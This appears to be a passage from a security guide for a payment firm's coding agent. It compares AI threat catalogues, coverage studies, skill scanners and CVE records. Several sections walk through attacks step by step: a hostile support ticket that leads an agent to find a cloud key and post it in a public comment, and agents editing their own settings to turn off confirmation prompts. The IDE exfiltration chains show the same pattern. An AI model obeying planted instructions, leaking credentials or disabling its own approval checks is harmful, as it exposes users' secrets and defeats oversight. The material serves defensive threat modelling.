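OWASP's older list covers any application built on a language model, including ones that only produce text. It first appeared in 2023, and OWASP (2026) dates the current, third edition to 3 August 2026. The ten categories are the same as in the 2025 edition, but Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that eight changed position and one was renamed. "System prompt leakage" became "hidden context exposure", which covers any text that users don't normally see but an attacker can read back. At Penhallow this could include AGENTS.md and the agent's tool descriptions.

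OWASP changed the method behind its 2026 LLM Top 10 more than it changed the categories. For the first time, it compared its community's vote with a collection of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, reports that the collection contains 7,714 incidents and that the ranking is still based mainly on the vote.

Practitioners again voted prompt injection the top risk, although Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that there are relatively few recorded cases. Practitioners may overrate it because researchers demonstrate it so often. But the incident data may also undercount it, since a company that loses a key may never learn that a line in a support ticket was the cause. The low count is therefore a poor reason to rank prompt injection lower.

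Excessive agency, the risk of giving a system more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, rose to third place. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, says in OWASP's September 2026 announcement that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, scored excessive agency far below prompt injection in their DREAD ratings for MCP.

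OWASP changes the order between editions, so an identifier such as LLM03 means little without a year. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a vendor's guide that covers updates up to February 2026, lists data poisoning as LLM03, supply chain as LLM05 and model theft as LLM10, although OWASP dropped model theft in the 2025 edition. If Penhallow copied that table into its threat model, an auditor who looked up the numbers in the 2025 edition would find different risks.

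### Newer lists for MCP and skills

OWASP is also developing lists for two kinds of extension. Its MCP Top 10 is still in beta. OWASP places it in the third of five phases on the road map, in which people try the list and comment on it. Each entry names a problem and describes how it arises, and some also give advice.

*OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, a project led by Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, is at version 0.5. It gives each entry a severity and a short set of measures. "No governance", for example, is rated medium, and its measures are an inventory, audits and identity controls. Under OWASP's *Community & Contribution Guide*, anyone can propose material by describing a finding in a public issue, submitting the text as a pull request and taking part in peer review. Leung and colleagues noted that the list was still an incubator project in May 2026 and called it the most volatile part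 of their collection of threats.

The table lists the skills risks in the order used by a blog summary, also titled *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026). It lists the language model risks as ranked in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Risks in the same row are not necessarily related.

| No. | Language model applications (2026) | MCP (beta) | Skills (version 0.5) |
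|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Token mismanagement and secret exposure | Malicious skills |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Privilege escalation via scope creep | Supply chain compromise |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Tool poisoning | Over-privileged skills |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Software supply chain attacks and dependency tampering | Insecure metadata |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Command injection and execution | Unsafe deserialization (loading stored data in a way that can run code) |
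| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Prompt injection via contextual payloads | Weak isolation |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insufficient authentication and authorization | Update drift |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Lack of audit and telemetry | Poor scanning |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the indexes that applications search for text) | Shadow MCP servers | No governance |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Context injection and over-sharing | Cross-platform reuse |

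Unlike the agentic list, the MCP list has an entry on record-keeping, "lack of audit and telemetry". In it, OWASP recommends keeping detailed logs of tool calls, changes to the agent's context and its exchanges with users in an audit trail that nobody can alter. Penhallow needs the same for its session log (row 19). Another entry, "shadow MCP servers", describes servers that developers start for convenience without telling the security team, often with default passwords. Penhallow's monthly log check would catch these.

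"Update drift" describes the risk in row 7, where someone swaps the refund skill's script after the team has approved it. The blog summary of the skills list mentions ClawHavoc, a campaign involving more than 1,180 malicious skills, so a developer who downloads a skill from a stranger takes a real risk. The MCP and skills lists are more specific than the broader ones, but Penhallow should expect names and numbers to change before either becomes final.

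### MITRE ATLAS

Every technique in MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is something an attacker does. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a way to achieve that goal, and it may have narrower sub-techniques. MITRE also lists mitigations and links them to the techniques they counter.

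Case studies show how attackers combine techniques in a single attack. Vectra AI mentions one in which an attacker hijacks a financial transaction through Microsoft 365 Copilot, and another about a compromised MCP server. As a payment company, Penhallow would do well to start with these two. It can skip many of the entries about poisoning training data or copying a model, because it rents its model and the supplier has to deal with most of those attacks.

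ATLAS also labels techniques by maturity, meaning how much evidence there is that they work. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research or an academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, or in a red team exercise, where friendly experts play the attacker.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

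These labels help a team defend its priorities to a budget committee, but they measure evidence of use, not the likelihood of an attack on Penhallow or the damage it would do. A technique can also stay labelled "demonstrated" because the victims of real attacks never worked out what happened.

ATLAS is growing quickly. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Version 5.1.0, from November, had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies. Some of the growth comes from dividing entries more finely. Eight of the 15 techniques and sub-techniques added in the September update were subdivisions of a broader entry, such as separate forms of "discover AI agent configuration" for tool definitions and for activation triggers.

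MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. Vectra AI dates version 5.4.0 to February 2026 and lists two of its additions, "publish poisoned AI agent tool" and "escape to host". The second matters to Penhallow because its agent runs in a container, and an attacker who escapes to the host reaches the machine underneath. MITRE released further updates in the spring, so Penhallow should record which release it used. MITRE distributes the catalogue as a data file, so the team can compare two releases automatically and read only what changed.

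New entries often come from companies. Anyone can submit a technique, mitigation or case study, and Zenity developed the first set of agent techniques with MITRE. A larger group contributed through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations, including five banks (Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered) and the hospital company HCA Healthcare. The project helped add or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

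The banks' involvement makes ATLAS more likely to cover attacks that Penhallow will face, but the catalogue still doesn't cover accidents or proof. When an agent deletes the only copy of a file by mistake, there is no adversary and so no technique to record. The same applies to every entry in Penhallow's column on what could go wrong without an attacker.

A catalogue may also cover a subject under a different name. Akto, a security vendor, points out that ATLAS has no technique named after MCP. A team that searches for "MCP" might conclude that ATLAS doesn't cover it, although entries such as AI Agent Tool Invocation cover much of the subject.

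MITRE (2026) also used the catalogue in its own investigation, published in February 2026, of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The investigators matched attack patterns to ATLAS techniques and then looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Defending a chokepoint can stop several attacks at once, so this is a good use of the catalogue for a small team. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, gives a more modest reason to use ATLAS. It has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

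### MAESTRO and the NIST taxonomy

MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), divides an agent system into seven layers, from the bottom up: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. A team asks what could go wrong in each layer, then how a problem in one layer could spread to others. The CSA revises the framework using feedback from people who apply it.

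In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) ran their own scanner, TITO, on a sample agent that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. It found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats. The most instructive finding was an unchecked path through MAESTRO layers 1, 3 and 4, in which a user's text influenced the model, the model chose the tools and the tools acted on outside systems. The agent also stored conversations in long-term memory, so one successful injection could affect later sessions.

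TITO reads code, so it works best on layers 1 to 3. Leath and Huang write that the other four layers will also need information from running systems and their settings. For Penhallow, such a scan will therefore not check the approval before deployment (row 18) or the completeness of the session log (row 19). Leath and Huang also make the broader claim that every agent with access to tools has critical findings, which is plausible but of little help to a team deciding which of its agents to fix first.

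The layers are not always clear-cut. Leath and Huang describe layer 4 in one place as deployment infrastructure and in another as the agent's interaction with tools and its environment. Two analysts at Penhallow could put the same MCP server in different layers, so they should agree on a rule before they start.

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), is mainly a dictionary of attacks on machine learning. It sorts them by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it draws on a literature review and conversations with specialists. The latest final edition, published in March 2025, covers predictive models and models that generate text, and includes a part on agents.

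NIST published a draft successor to the 2025 edition on 9 November 2026. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents, indexes them separately, and is open for comment until 18 December. It uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI", so a search for "AI systems" may return fewer results than expected. Penhallow should cite the 2025 edition in documents that an auditor will read until NIST finishes the new one. NIST's control overlays for AI are a separate project and are also unfinished.

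### Overlapping authors

Some people work on several catalogues. Apostol Vassilev of NIST co-wrote the NIST taxonomy and sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list. Bargury, whose company supplied techniques to ATLAS, sat on the same board. Ken Huang leads OWASP's skills list and co-wrote the CSA article on MAESTRO. This overlap is normal in a young field and helps keep terms consistent. But when OWASP, ATLAS and NIST all include a threat, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three groups worked independently.

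Many contributors also sell security products. They see attacks up close but, like SafeDep, have a reason to emphasise problems their products can detect.

Although the catalogues share authors, they classify prompt injection differently. In *SoK*, a study of how attackers construct prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared 44 earlier classification schemes and found that NIST, ATLAS and OWASP have little in common beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. In a direct injection the attacker is the user, and in an indirect one the attacker plants text in something the model reads. They treat poisoned tools, poisoned memory and hostile messages between agents as new channels for familiar kinds of text. By that reasoning, ASI01, ASI04, ASI06 and ASI07 could all describe the same attack delivered through different channels.

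The official mappings between catalogues connect only the names of entries. OWASP's 2026 list for language models, for example, has mappings to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and OWASP's own agentic list. Penhallow can use these to find the relevant entry in another catalogue, but then has to check whether it fits.

### One hostile ticket in three catalogues

A stranger sends Penhallow's support address a message about a failed refund that contains hidden instructions for an automated assistant. A clerk pastes the message into a ticket, and a developer asks the agent to fix the problem. The agent reads the ticket, follows the hidden instructions, finds the forgotten cloud key in its container and posts the key in a comment that the customer can see.

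| Step | OWASP agentic list | ATLAS | MAESTRO | What Penhallow has to find out itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adopts the instructions in the ticket | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection | Layer 1, foundation model | Who can put text into a ticket |
| It uses its shell to search for keys | ASI02 Tool Misuse | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Layer 3, agent frameworks | Which commands run without approval |
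| It reads the cloud key | ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Layer 4, tools and environment | That the key is there, and what it unlocks |
| It posts the key in a comment | ASI02 Tool Misuse | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Layer 4, tools and environment | Which comments customers can see |
| The company investigates | No matching title | No technique, as the attacker has finished | Layers 5 and 6, observability and compliance | Whether the log links the ticket to the comment |

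The team can use the OWASP entries to quickly explain to managers that an attacker changed the agent's goal, and that the agent misused its tools and had access to a key it should not have had. The entries also point to general remedies, such as fewer permissions. But they don't put the events in order, and the team needs the order to see where it could interrupt the attack.

ATLAS is more precise about the order and each step. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* describes an attacker who uses an agent's tools to search for credentials in places such as code repositories, document stores and email. That should prompt Penhallow to search its own repositories for keys. The definition doesn't mention keys saved in containers, so the team has to think of that itself. The page also doesn't yet link the technique to anything in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences.

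PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, lists this technique as demonstrated and links it to one mitigation, which is to keep the parts of an agent system separate. At Penhallow, one process could read the ticket and pass a short description of the bug to a second process, which would edit the code without access to the ticket. A hostile instruction could still get into the description, so the team would have to restrict what the first process can pass on.

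The last step of the leak matches MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, in which an agent can hide sensitive data in the input to a tool, as part of an action that looks legitimate. A list of approved tools would not stop the leak, because the ticket tool is meant for posting comments. PromptRiskDB rates this technique as realized. The attack needs both steps, so Penhallow would be wrong to deal only with the "realized" one and postpone the "demonstrated" one.

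In the mitigation PromptRiskDB describes for this step, the agent's tools can inherit their access limits from the user or from the agent that calls them. That would help if the attacker were the user, but here the user is Penhallow's developer, who is entitled to read the key and comment on the ticket, so inherited permissions would allow the whole attack. The stricter rule that David C passes on would stop it by leaving the agent with only the customer's rights. Penhallow could apply that rule and still get the bug fixed by splitting the work between two processes.

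With MAESTRO, the team sees the attack as one path through the system and asks why nothing checks the model's decisions between layers 3 and 4. Leath and Huang found the same weakness in their sample agent, where an attacker could use the existing notification tool to send data out. Penhallow could add a check that scans every outgoing comment for text that looks like a key. An attacker might evade it by having the agent encode the key first, so the check should supplement removing keys from the container.

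The layers for observability and compliance also prompt the team to ask about evidence, which the other two catalogues did not do in this example. But a layer's name doesn't specify which evidence to keep. To reconstruct this leak, Penhallow would need the ticket text as the agent received it, the command that read the key, the comment, and the identity the agent used to post it. A session log that stores all of this in full also stores the stolen key, so the team has to revoke the key as well as delete the comment.

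## Studies that measure how much the catalogues cover

The hostile ticket attack at Penhallow had five steps. OWASP's agentic list and ATLAS each had an entry for four of them (80%), and MAESTRO had a layer for all five (100%). But MAESTRO's layers for the last step, the investigation, did not specify which records Penhallow should keep.

Coverage is the share of a stated list of threats that a catalogue addresses to a stated depth, so the percentage depends on both the list and the depth. For example, OWASP's entry on identity and privilege abuse covers the forgotten cloud key (row 10) if a matching name is enough. If Penhallow needs to learn from the catalogue where to look for such keys, ATLAS covers the threat only in part, because its technique omits containers.

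### Sixteen frameworks scored against 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) presents what it describes as the first empirical comparison of its kind. It concerns systems in which several agents share memory and pass work to each other.

They began with an 86-chapter technical description of such systems and had a generative AI go through it component by component, proposing about 1,700 candidate threats. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidates, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. The list they used for scoring has 193 main threats in nine categories.

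Each of 16 frameworks has a score for each threat, 3,088 scores in total. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. The scale has no zero, so a framework that never mentions a threat still gets a 1. Nguyen and colleagues count a threat as covered if it scores 2 or more. The table converts some of their percentages into numbers of threats.

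| Framework | At least moderate guidance | Direct and specific guidance |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic documents | 126 (65.3%) | 28 |
| Generative AI toolkit from the US Department of Defense | 120 (62.2%) | 9 |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services employees | 120 (62.2%) | 6 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 102 (52.8%) | 19 |
| Responsible AI guidelines from the US Defense Innovation Unit | 12 (6.2%) | 0 |

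OWASP leads on both counts. It covers 126 of the 193 threats on the list, but gives specific instructions for only 28, or about one in seven of the full list. The other 98 it covers get moderate guidance, and the remaining 67 get minimal guidance or none. Its average score is (67 × 1 + 98 × 2 + 28 × 3) ÷ 193, or about 1.8, slightly below "moderate".

The ranking below OWASP depends on how detailed a team needs the guidance to be. The Defense Department's toolkit ranks above ATLAS if moderate guidance is enough, but ATLAS gives direct guidance on about twice as many threats. Moderate guidance can also be of little use to an engineer. The US Government Accountability Office's framework for auditing AI gets a 2 on 79 threats, although Nguyen and colleagues note that it contains no specific technical controls. For example, it calls for an agency to be able to trace what a system did but doesn't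 explain how. That might help Penhallow's compliance officer, but it would not help a developer setting up the session log.

The 65.3% is also the combined coverage of five OWASP documents, including the longer taxonomy and the advice for developers. A team that reads only the ten headline risks will get less coverage.

### Where the frameworks are weakest

Across all 16 frameworks, non-determinism has the lowest average score, at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Non-determinism here means problems that arise because an agent can act differently each time it gets the same request. Since every covered threat scores at least 2, these averages mean that at most 23% of non-determinism scores and at most 34% of data leakage scores reach the "covered" level.

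Both subjects matter to Penhallow because an agent that asked before sending a refund in Monday's test may not ask on Tuesday, and every prompt can carry card numbers to the model's provider. But many of the gaps that lower these averages have little to do with either problem. The poorly covered parts of data leakage include graphics-card memory and load-balancer traffic, which are mostly the provider's concern.

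The five threats on which every framework scored 1 are similarly remote. Three concern two specialised planning methods, Monte Carlo tree search and hierarchical task networks, and one concerns the exploitation of efficiency settings. The fifth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all category, so it is hard to see how any framework could have addressed it directly.

### Does no framework cover a majority of any category?

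According to the study's abstract, no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. That can't be true if "coverage" means the same thing there as in OWASP's overall figure of 65.3%. A framework's overall share is a weighted average of its shares in the nine categories, so OWASP must cover at least 65.3% of the threats in one of them.

The category scores confirm this. OWASP scores a total of 41 points across the 19 threats to identity and provenance (knowing which agent did something and where data came from), an average of 2.16. Even if every covered threat scored 3 and all the others scored 1, OWASP would need to cover at least 11 of the 19 to reach that total. It also covers most of the threats in two other categories, agent-tool coupling and memory poisoning.

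In a later chart caption, Nguyen and colleagues claim more narrowly that no category's average score across the 16 frameworks reaches 1.6, which they treat as the point where most frameworks give meaningful guidance. The highest average is 1.578, for memory poisoning. The averages describe the frameworks as a group, not the best one in each category. The threshold is also rough. If nine of the 16 frameworks scored 2 and the other seven scored 1, most would give meaningful guidance, but the average would be only 1.56.

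Penhallow can therefore conclude from the study that a framework chosen at random will probably cover little of any given subject, though some may cover particular subjects well.

### How the list of 193 shapes the result

The prompts required the AI to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for single AI systems, including those in NIST's publications. The resulting list therefore leaves out much of what the older catalogues cover well. NIST's risk management framework and its taxonomy of attacks, assessed together, scored 48.7% on this list.

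The categories also vary widely in size. Non-determinism, data leakage and trust exploitation have 34 threats each and together make up 53% of the list. Injection, which practitioners rank as the highest risk for language model applications, has seven, so perfect guidance on it would raise a catalogue's score by less than four percentage points.

The study also used the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which predates many of its techniques for agents, so the 52.8% figure is out of date and probably too low.

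The review was thin for a list of this size, and the analysis doesn't report who assigned the 3,088 scores or how often two people would have agreed on them. OWASP leads the next two frameworks by only six threats, so a few different judgements about what counts as indirect guidance could change the order. The broad finding that specific guidance is much scarcer than general guidance would hold even with considerable disagreement.

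Penhallow has one coding agent, so a list about groups of agents is a poor measure of its threat model but still a useful source of questions. One entry describes an approval request that goes through automatically when nobody responds in time, which an attacker could submit on a Friday evening. Penhallow should check that none of its gates work like that.

Another entry describes a hypothetical mortgage lender whose four agents each write to a separate database. An investigator needs 4.5 hours to reconstruct one lending decision, compared with half an hour if the records were linked. Those times are not measurements, but Penhallow has a similar problem with one agent, because the ticket, session log, commit and deployment record are in different systems (rows 19 and 20).

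The highest-scoring framework in the timing and monitoring category is a general one, published in 2023 by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It scores well because of its ordinary IT controls, but it has no guidance on prompt injection or approval workflows. A team that wants better records may learn more from a conventional security standard than from a catalogue about agents.

### Cisco's case against ATLAS

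A company can also measure coverage against its own list of subjects that a catalogue should include. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) compares ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists and industry guidelines on seven dimensions. ATLAS gets a "yes" for AI security, a "partial" for both lifecycle and supply chain, and a "no" for the other four: harmful content, multiple agents and tools, media other than text, and the integration of all these subjects.

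They argue that ATLAS relies on documented attacks when it should also cover attacks that might come next, and that it does not prescribe controls or governance practices. The first criticism is fair, since even the techniques ATLAS labels "feasible" have worked in research. But ATLAS does list mitigations, though some are very general, so the criticism about controls is only partly right.

The "no" for multiple agents and tools is harder to accept. The hostile ticket matched three ATLAS techniques that involve an agent's tools, and Nguyen and colleagues ranked an earlier release of ATLAS first of 16 frameworks on trust between agents. The two assessments used different tests, and neither gives a method that someone else could follow to grade a catalogue from its text.

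Cisco's competing framework gets a "yes" on all seven dimensions. Those dimensions closely follow the principles Chang and colleagues set for the framework's design, so it was bound to do well. It contains 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, 25 of which are types of harmful content, such as profanity and animal abuse. A company that runs a public chatbot may need those 25, but they add nothing to a threat model for an agent that edits refund code.

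Other parts are more useful to Penhallow. Cisco separates malicious packages, packages with deceptively similar names, and packages replaced after approval. These categories are more specific than OWASP's single supply chain entry, and they fit the refund skill (row 7) and the packages the agent installs (row 22).

None of the seven dimensions covers accidents or proof. Cisco organises its technical threats by attackers' goals, so accidents don't fit naturally into its framework, just as they don't in ATLAS. The only subtechnique named for logging is "Logging Sensitive Conversations", listed under surveillance. That one is relevant to Penhallow because its logs may hold card data, but the list has no subtechnique for missing logs, which Penhallow also has to worry about.

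### Tools and test suites measured against OWASP

Researchers who build a security tool often compare it with OWASP's lists to show how many of the listed threats it covers. A low score means that the tool misses some of those threats, not that OWASP's lists are incomplete.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, built a collection of 4,047 recorded agent sessions for testing attack detectors. Each recording combines the agent's transcript with a trace of what its processes asked the operating system to do. The attacks fully represent 11 of 25 OWASP categories, partly represent three and leave out the other 11. Ten of the 25 categories come from the 2025 list for language models and 15 from the first version of the longer agentic taxonomy.

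Even "in full" means only that the collection contains an attack of that kind. For supply chain risk in language model applications, it contains only one type of attack, in which someone tampers with the data format that a tool declares. A detector could do well on that attack and still miss an invented package name (row 22), which is also a supply chain risk.

The comparison is more useful for showing which attacks benchmarks leave out. King and colleagues checked eight earlier benchmarks for the same attacks and found that six do not test for audit log poisoning. If a supplier tells Penhallow that its product performs well on a public benchmark, the result probably does not show whether an attacker could corrupt the session log (row 19).

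*SingGuard-NSFA*, from a team at Ant Group, describes a guardrail, a model that inspects text and blocks what looks dangerous. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) compares its own 185 types of risk with three OWASP documents:

| OWASP document | Items covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for language model applications | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| Top 10 for agentic applications | 6 of 10 | 60% |

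One product therefore has three coverage figures, and a vendor could truthfully quote any of them. The middle document had 15 threats in the version that King and colleagues used and has 17 here, so a tool's percentage can fall when OWASP updates a document, even if the tool stays the same. Most of the 185 types of risk divide up the same few subjects, and four of the ten agentic risks still have no match.

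The gaps exist because the guardrail checks one user message or one response at a time, which makes it fast, and its developers excluded anything that requires looking beyond a single message. The missing items include failures that spread between agents, isolation of running code, supply chain integrity and audit logging. Leaving them out is sensible for a filter, but they make up much of what Penhallow's auditor will ask about.

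Even when an item counts as covered, the protection may not work as Penhallow expects. The guardrail first checks the user's message, which at Penhallow is the developer's harmless request to fix a bug. The hostile email arrives later, through the ticket server. *SingGuard-NSFA* leaves attacks that arrive through tools to the check on the agent's response, so the guardrail would have to detect this attack from its effect on what the agent writes.

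*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of 66 studies, recommends pairing each threat list with systematic testing. It compares the studies with 11 benchmarks and test environments to see which threats have evidence behind them and how realistic the tests were. Penhallow could do this on a small scale by noting, for each catalogue match, whether anyone has tested the recommended defence on an agent with similar tools.

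### Skill scanners that report different things

Penhallow might scan its refund skill before letting developers install it. In *Skill or Threat?* (November 2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues examined how far skill scanners agree with one another. They collected reports from four scanners on 386 skills from public marketplaces. They also ran three scanners, including one of the first four, on skills that an earlier benchmark had labelled malicious, and had complete reports for 317.

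Scanners use different names for risks, so the researchers translated every finding into a common set of mechanisms, such as code execution or manipulation of dependencies. They then counted each combination of a skill and a mechanism once. The marketplace reports contained 773 combinations, and 618 of them (79.9%) each came from only one scanner. For the malicious skills, 682 of 828 combinations (82.4%) did.

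Some of this disagreement is only about labels. In one malicious skill, a command downloaded a script from the internet and ran it immediately. Cisco's scanner labelled this a supply chain attack because the script's version wasn't pinned, while another scanner, Caterpillar, filed it under data exfiltration and described it as remote code execution. The study counts these as two different mechanisms, although both scanners flagged the same line.

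Other disagreements between scanners would change whether Penhallow approves a skill. One marketplace skill passed an access token to a script as part of a command. One scanner rated this a high-severity credentials problem and recommended blocking the skill. Another allowed the skill with a medium-severity warning about something else, and the remaining two allowed it without reporting the token. If Penhallow had used only one of the last two scanners, it would have approved the skill without learning about the token.

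A second scanner adds many findings. The best pair reported 91.5% of all the combinations found in the marketplace skills, and the best pair for the malicious skills reported 94.2%. These are shares of everything the scanners reported between them, a total that includes false alarms and omits any attack that every scanner missed. The study measures disagreement between scanners, so Penhallow can't read 94.2% as a detection rate or conclude that a single scanner misses 80% of attacks.

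Gao and colleagues also examined 168 threat categories from scanners, a standard and a set of detection rules. In 58.9% of them, the definition omits the harm the attacker is trying to cause. "Runs code from the internet", for example, could lead to stolen keys, a changed refund limit or nothing. At Penhallow, whoever reads the scanner's report has to connect the finding to an effect in the inventory before deciding how much it matters.

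### How much people miss when they work from a list

Older experiments on conventional software give some idea of how well people find threats with a checklist. In *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students in computer science apply STRIDE to a software design and compared the results with a reference analysis. About a fifth of the threats the students reported were wrong, and the students missed nearly two-thirds of the threats they should have found.

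Having all six STRIDE categories in front of them did not prevent the students' omissions. A category like "tampering" prompts people to look for changes to data, but they still have to understand the system well enough to see that the contents of a checkout field can end up in a log that an agent reads.

The study is a limited guide to Penhallow because its participants were students analysing an unfamiliar system that had no agent. Professionals who know their own system should do better. Every group used a checklist, so the experiment doesn't show whether STRIDE helped the students or narrowed what they looked for. If the experts who made the reference analysis also missed threats, the students may have missed more than the study counted.

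The difference between the two error rates is still useful, because a colleague can challenge a wrong threat that is written down but has nothing to review when a threat is missing. Penhallow could have two people fill in the inventory separately, then compare notes and look closely at the rows that only one of them wrote.

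## Vulnerability records for coding agents, and what gets no record

Penhallow checks its tools for known flaws with a vulnerability scanner, a program that compares installed software with published CVE records and lists the versions that need an update. The security team would like to show its auditor a clean scan as evidence that the coding agent is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on which flaws get a record and what each record contains.

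### How a flaw becomes a record

Usually a researcher reports a flaw to the supplier, which fixes it. An authorised organisation, often the supplier itself, then assigns a CVE number and publishes a record. Vulnerability databases add details such as the type of weakness and the affected versions. The scanner checks the software on Penhallow's machines against those versions, and someone installs the update.

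CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot from August 2025, went through this process. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the official record, contains severity ratings that work out at 7.8 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added that it had no evidence of exploitation but that a successful attack would have a "total" technical impact. The record also classes the attack as "local", which is easy to misread. The attacker doesn't have to be at the developer's machine, because the hostile text can arrive in a web page or a ticket.

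A scanner depends mostly on a record's list of affected versions. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773*, a copy of the record in another public database, lists only Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. But the researcher who published the flaw was working in VS Code, a different Microsoft editor. A scanner that relied only on this list would miss an old copy of VS Code.

Other organisations also sort the same record by product. The Linux distribution Debian marks it "NOT-FOR-US: Microsoft" on its page *CVE-2025-53773*. That is reasonable because Debian doesn't supply the software, but a developer can still run a Microsoft editor on a Debian machine. Penhallow therefore needs a scanner that covers both the operating system's packages and the tools its developers install themselves.

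### An agent that can edit its own settings

An agent that can edit files can often edit its own settings file. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the original account of CVE-2025-53773, describes how hostile text could lead Copilot to turn off its confirmation requests by editing the project's settings file. The attacker could then have Copilot run commands on the developer's machine. Each step used ordinary behaviour, since Copilot could write to project files, including the settings file, and the setting worked as intended.

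Microsoft's August patch closed that path but left another open. In November 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk reported bypassing the fix, in a post reproduced on Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* page. Microsoft fixed the second path under a separate identifier, CVE-2025-64660. A company that installed the August patch would have had a clean result for CVE-2025-53773 all autumn while the second path was still open.

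Hyrax (2026) describes a similar flaw in Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The user approved only the fetching of a web page, but the agent then changed the file that determines which programs Kiro starts. Kiro reloaded that file automatically. A warning sometimes appeared, but the user's answer did not affect the reload.

AWS had deployed a fix for Kiro by 3 April 2026, but the CVE number and public advisory did not appear until 22 July. For those 110 days, no scanner that relied on CVE records could have flagged an old copy. Companies that updated promptly had the fix anyway, but any that waited for a scanner alert before updating would have gone without it for that whole period.

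Anthropic also issued several patches before it assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a flaw in Claude Code, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. A hostile GitHub issue led Claude Code to run commands in one of Anthropic's own automated workflows, where it could reach credentials. The researchers warned that other organisations might have the same exposure because suppliers had shipped similar default configurations. Penhallow should check the workflow files behind its automatic build (row 17), since updating the agent may not change a file that somebody copied from an example.

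Penhallow can also block many of these attacks without waiting for a record. It can store the agent's settings (row 5) where the agent has no write permission, then test that an attempt to change them fails.

### IDEsaster

In December 2025 The Hacker News reported on a larger group of flaws that Marzouk had found over six months and named IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in tools for running and testing software. Marzouk examined IDEs with their own agents as well as assistants that plug into an IDE, and looked for attacks that combine three steps:

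1. Hostile text takes control of the agent.
2. The agent uses a tool that needs no approval.
3. That tool sets off an ordinary feature of the editor, which leaks data or runs a program.

Marzouk found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which had CVE numbers at the time of the report. Every AI IDE tested was vulnerable. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

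One of the attacks uses an editor feature that predates agents. A data file can give a web address for a description of its expected format, and the editor fetches that description to check the file. An agent under an attacker's control can read a secret, then write a file that makes the editor send the secret to the attacker's server. Because the editor makes the web request, a network limit on the agent's container (row 15) might not stop the request if the editor runs outside the container.

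Marzouk argues that suppliers "effectively ignore the base software" in their threat models because they assume features that have been there for years are safe. Penhallow's row 21 similarly omits the editor, though it lists the model and the harness, so the team should add the editor and its version there.

The table shows how suppliers recorded three of the attacks. A dash means The Hacker News did not list the product for that attack.

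| Product | Data leak through a format request | Running code through editor settings | Running code through workspace files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | CVE-2025-49150 | CVE-2025-54130 | CVE-2025-61590 |
| Roo Code | CVE-2025-53097 | CVE-2025-53536 | CVE-2025-58372 |
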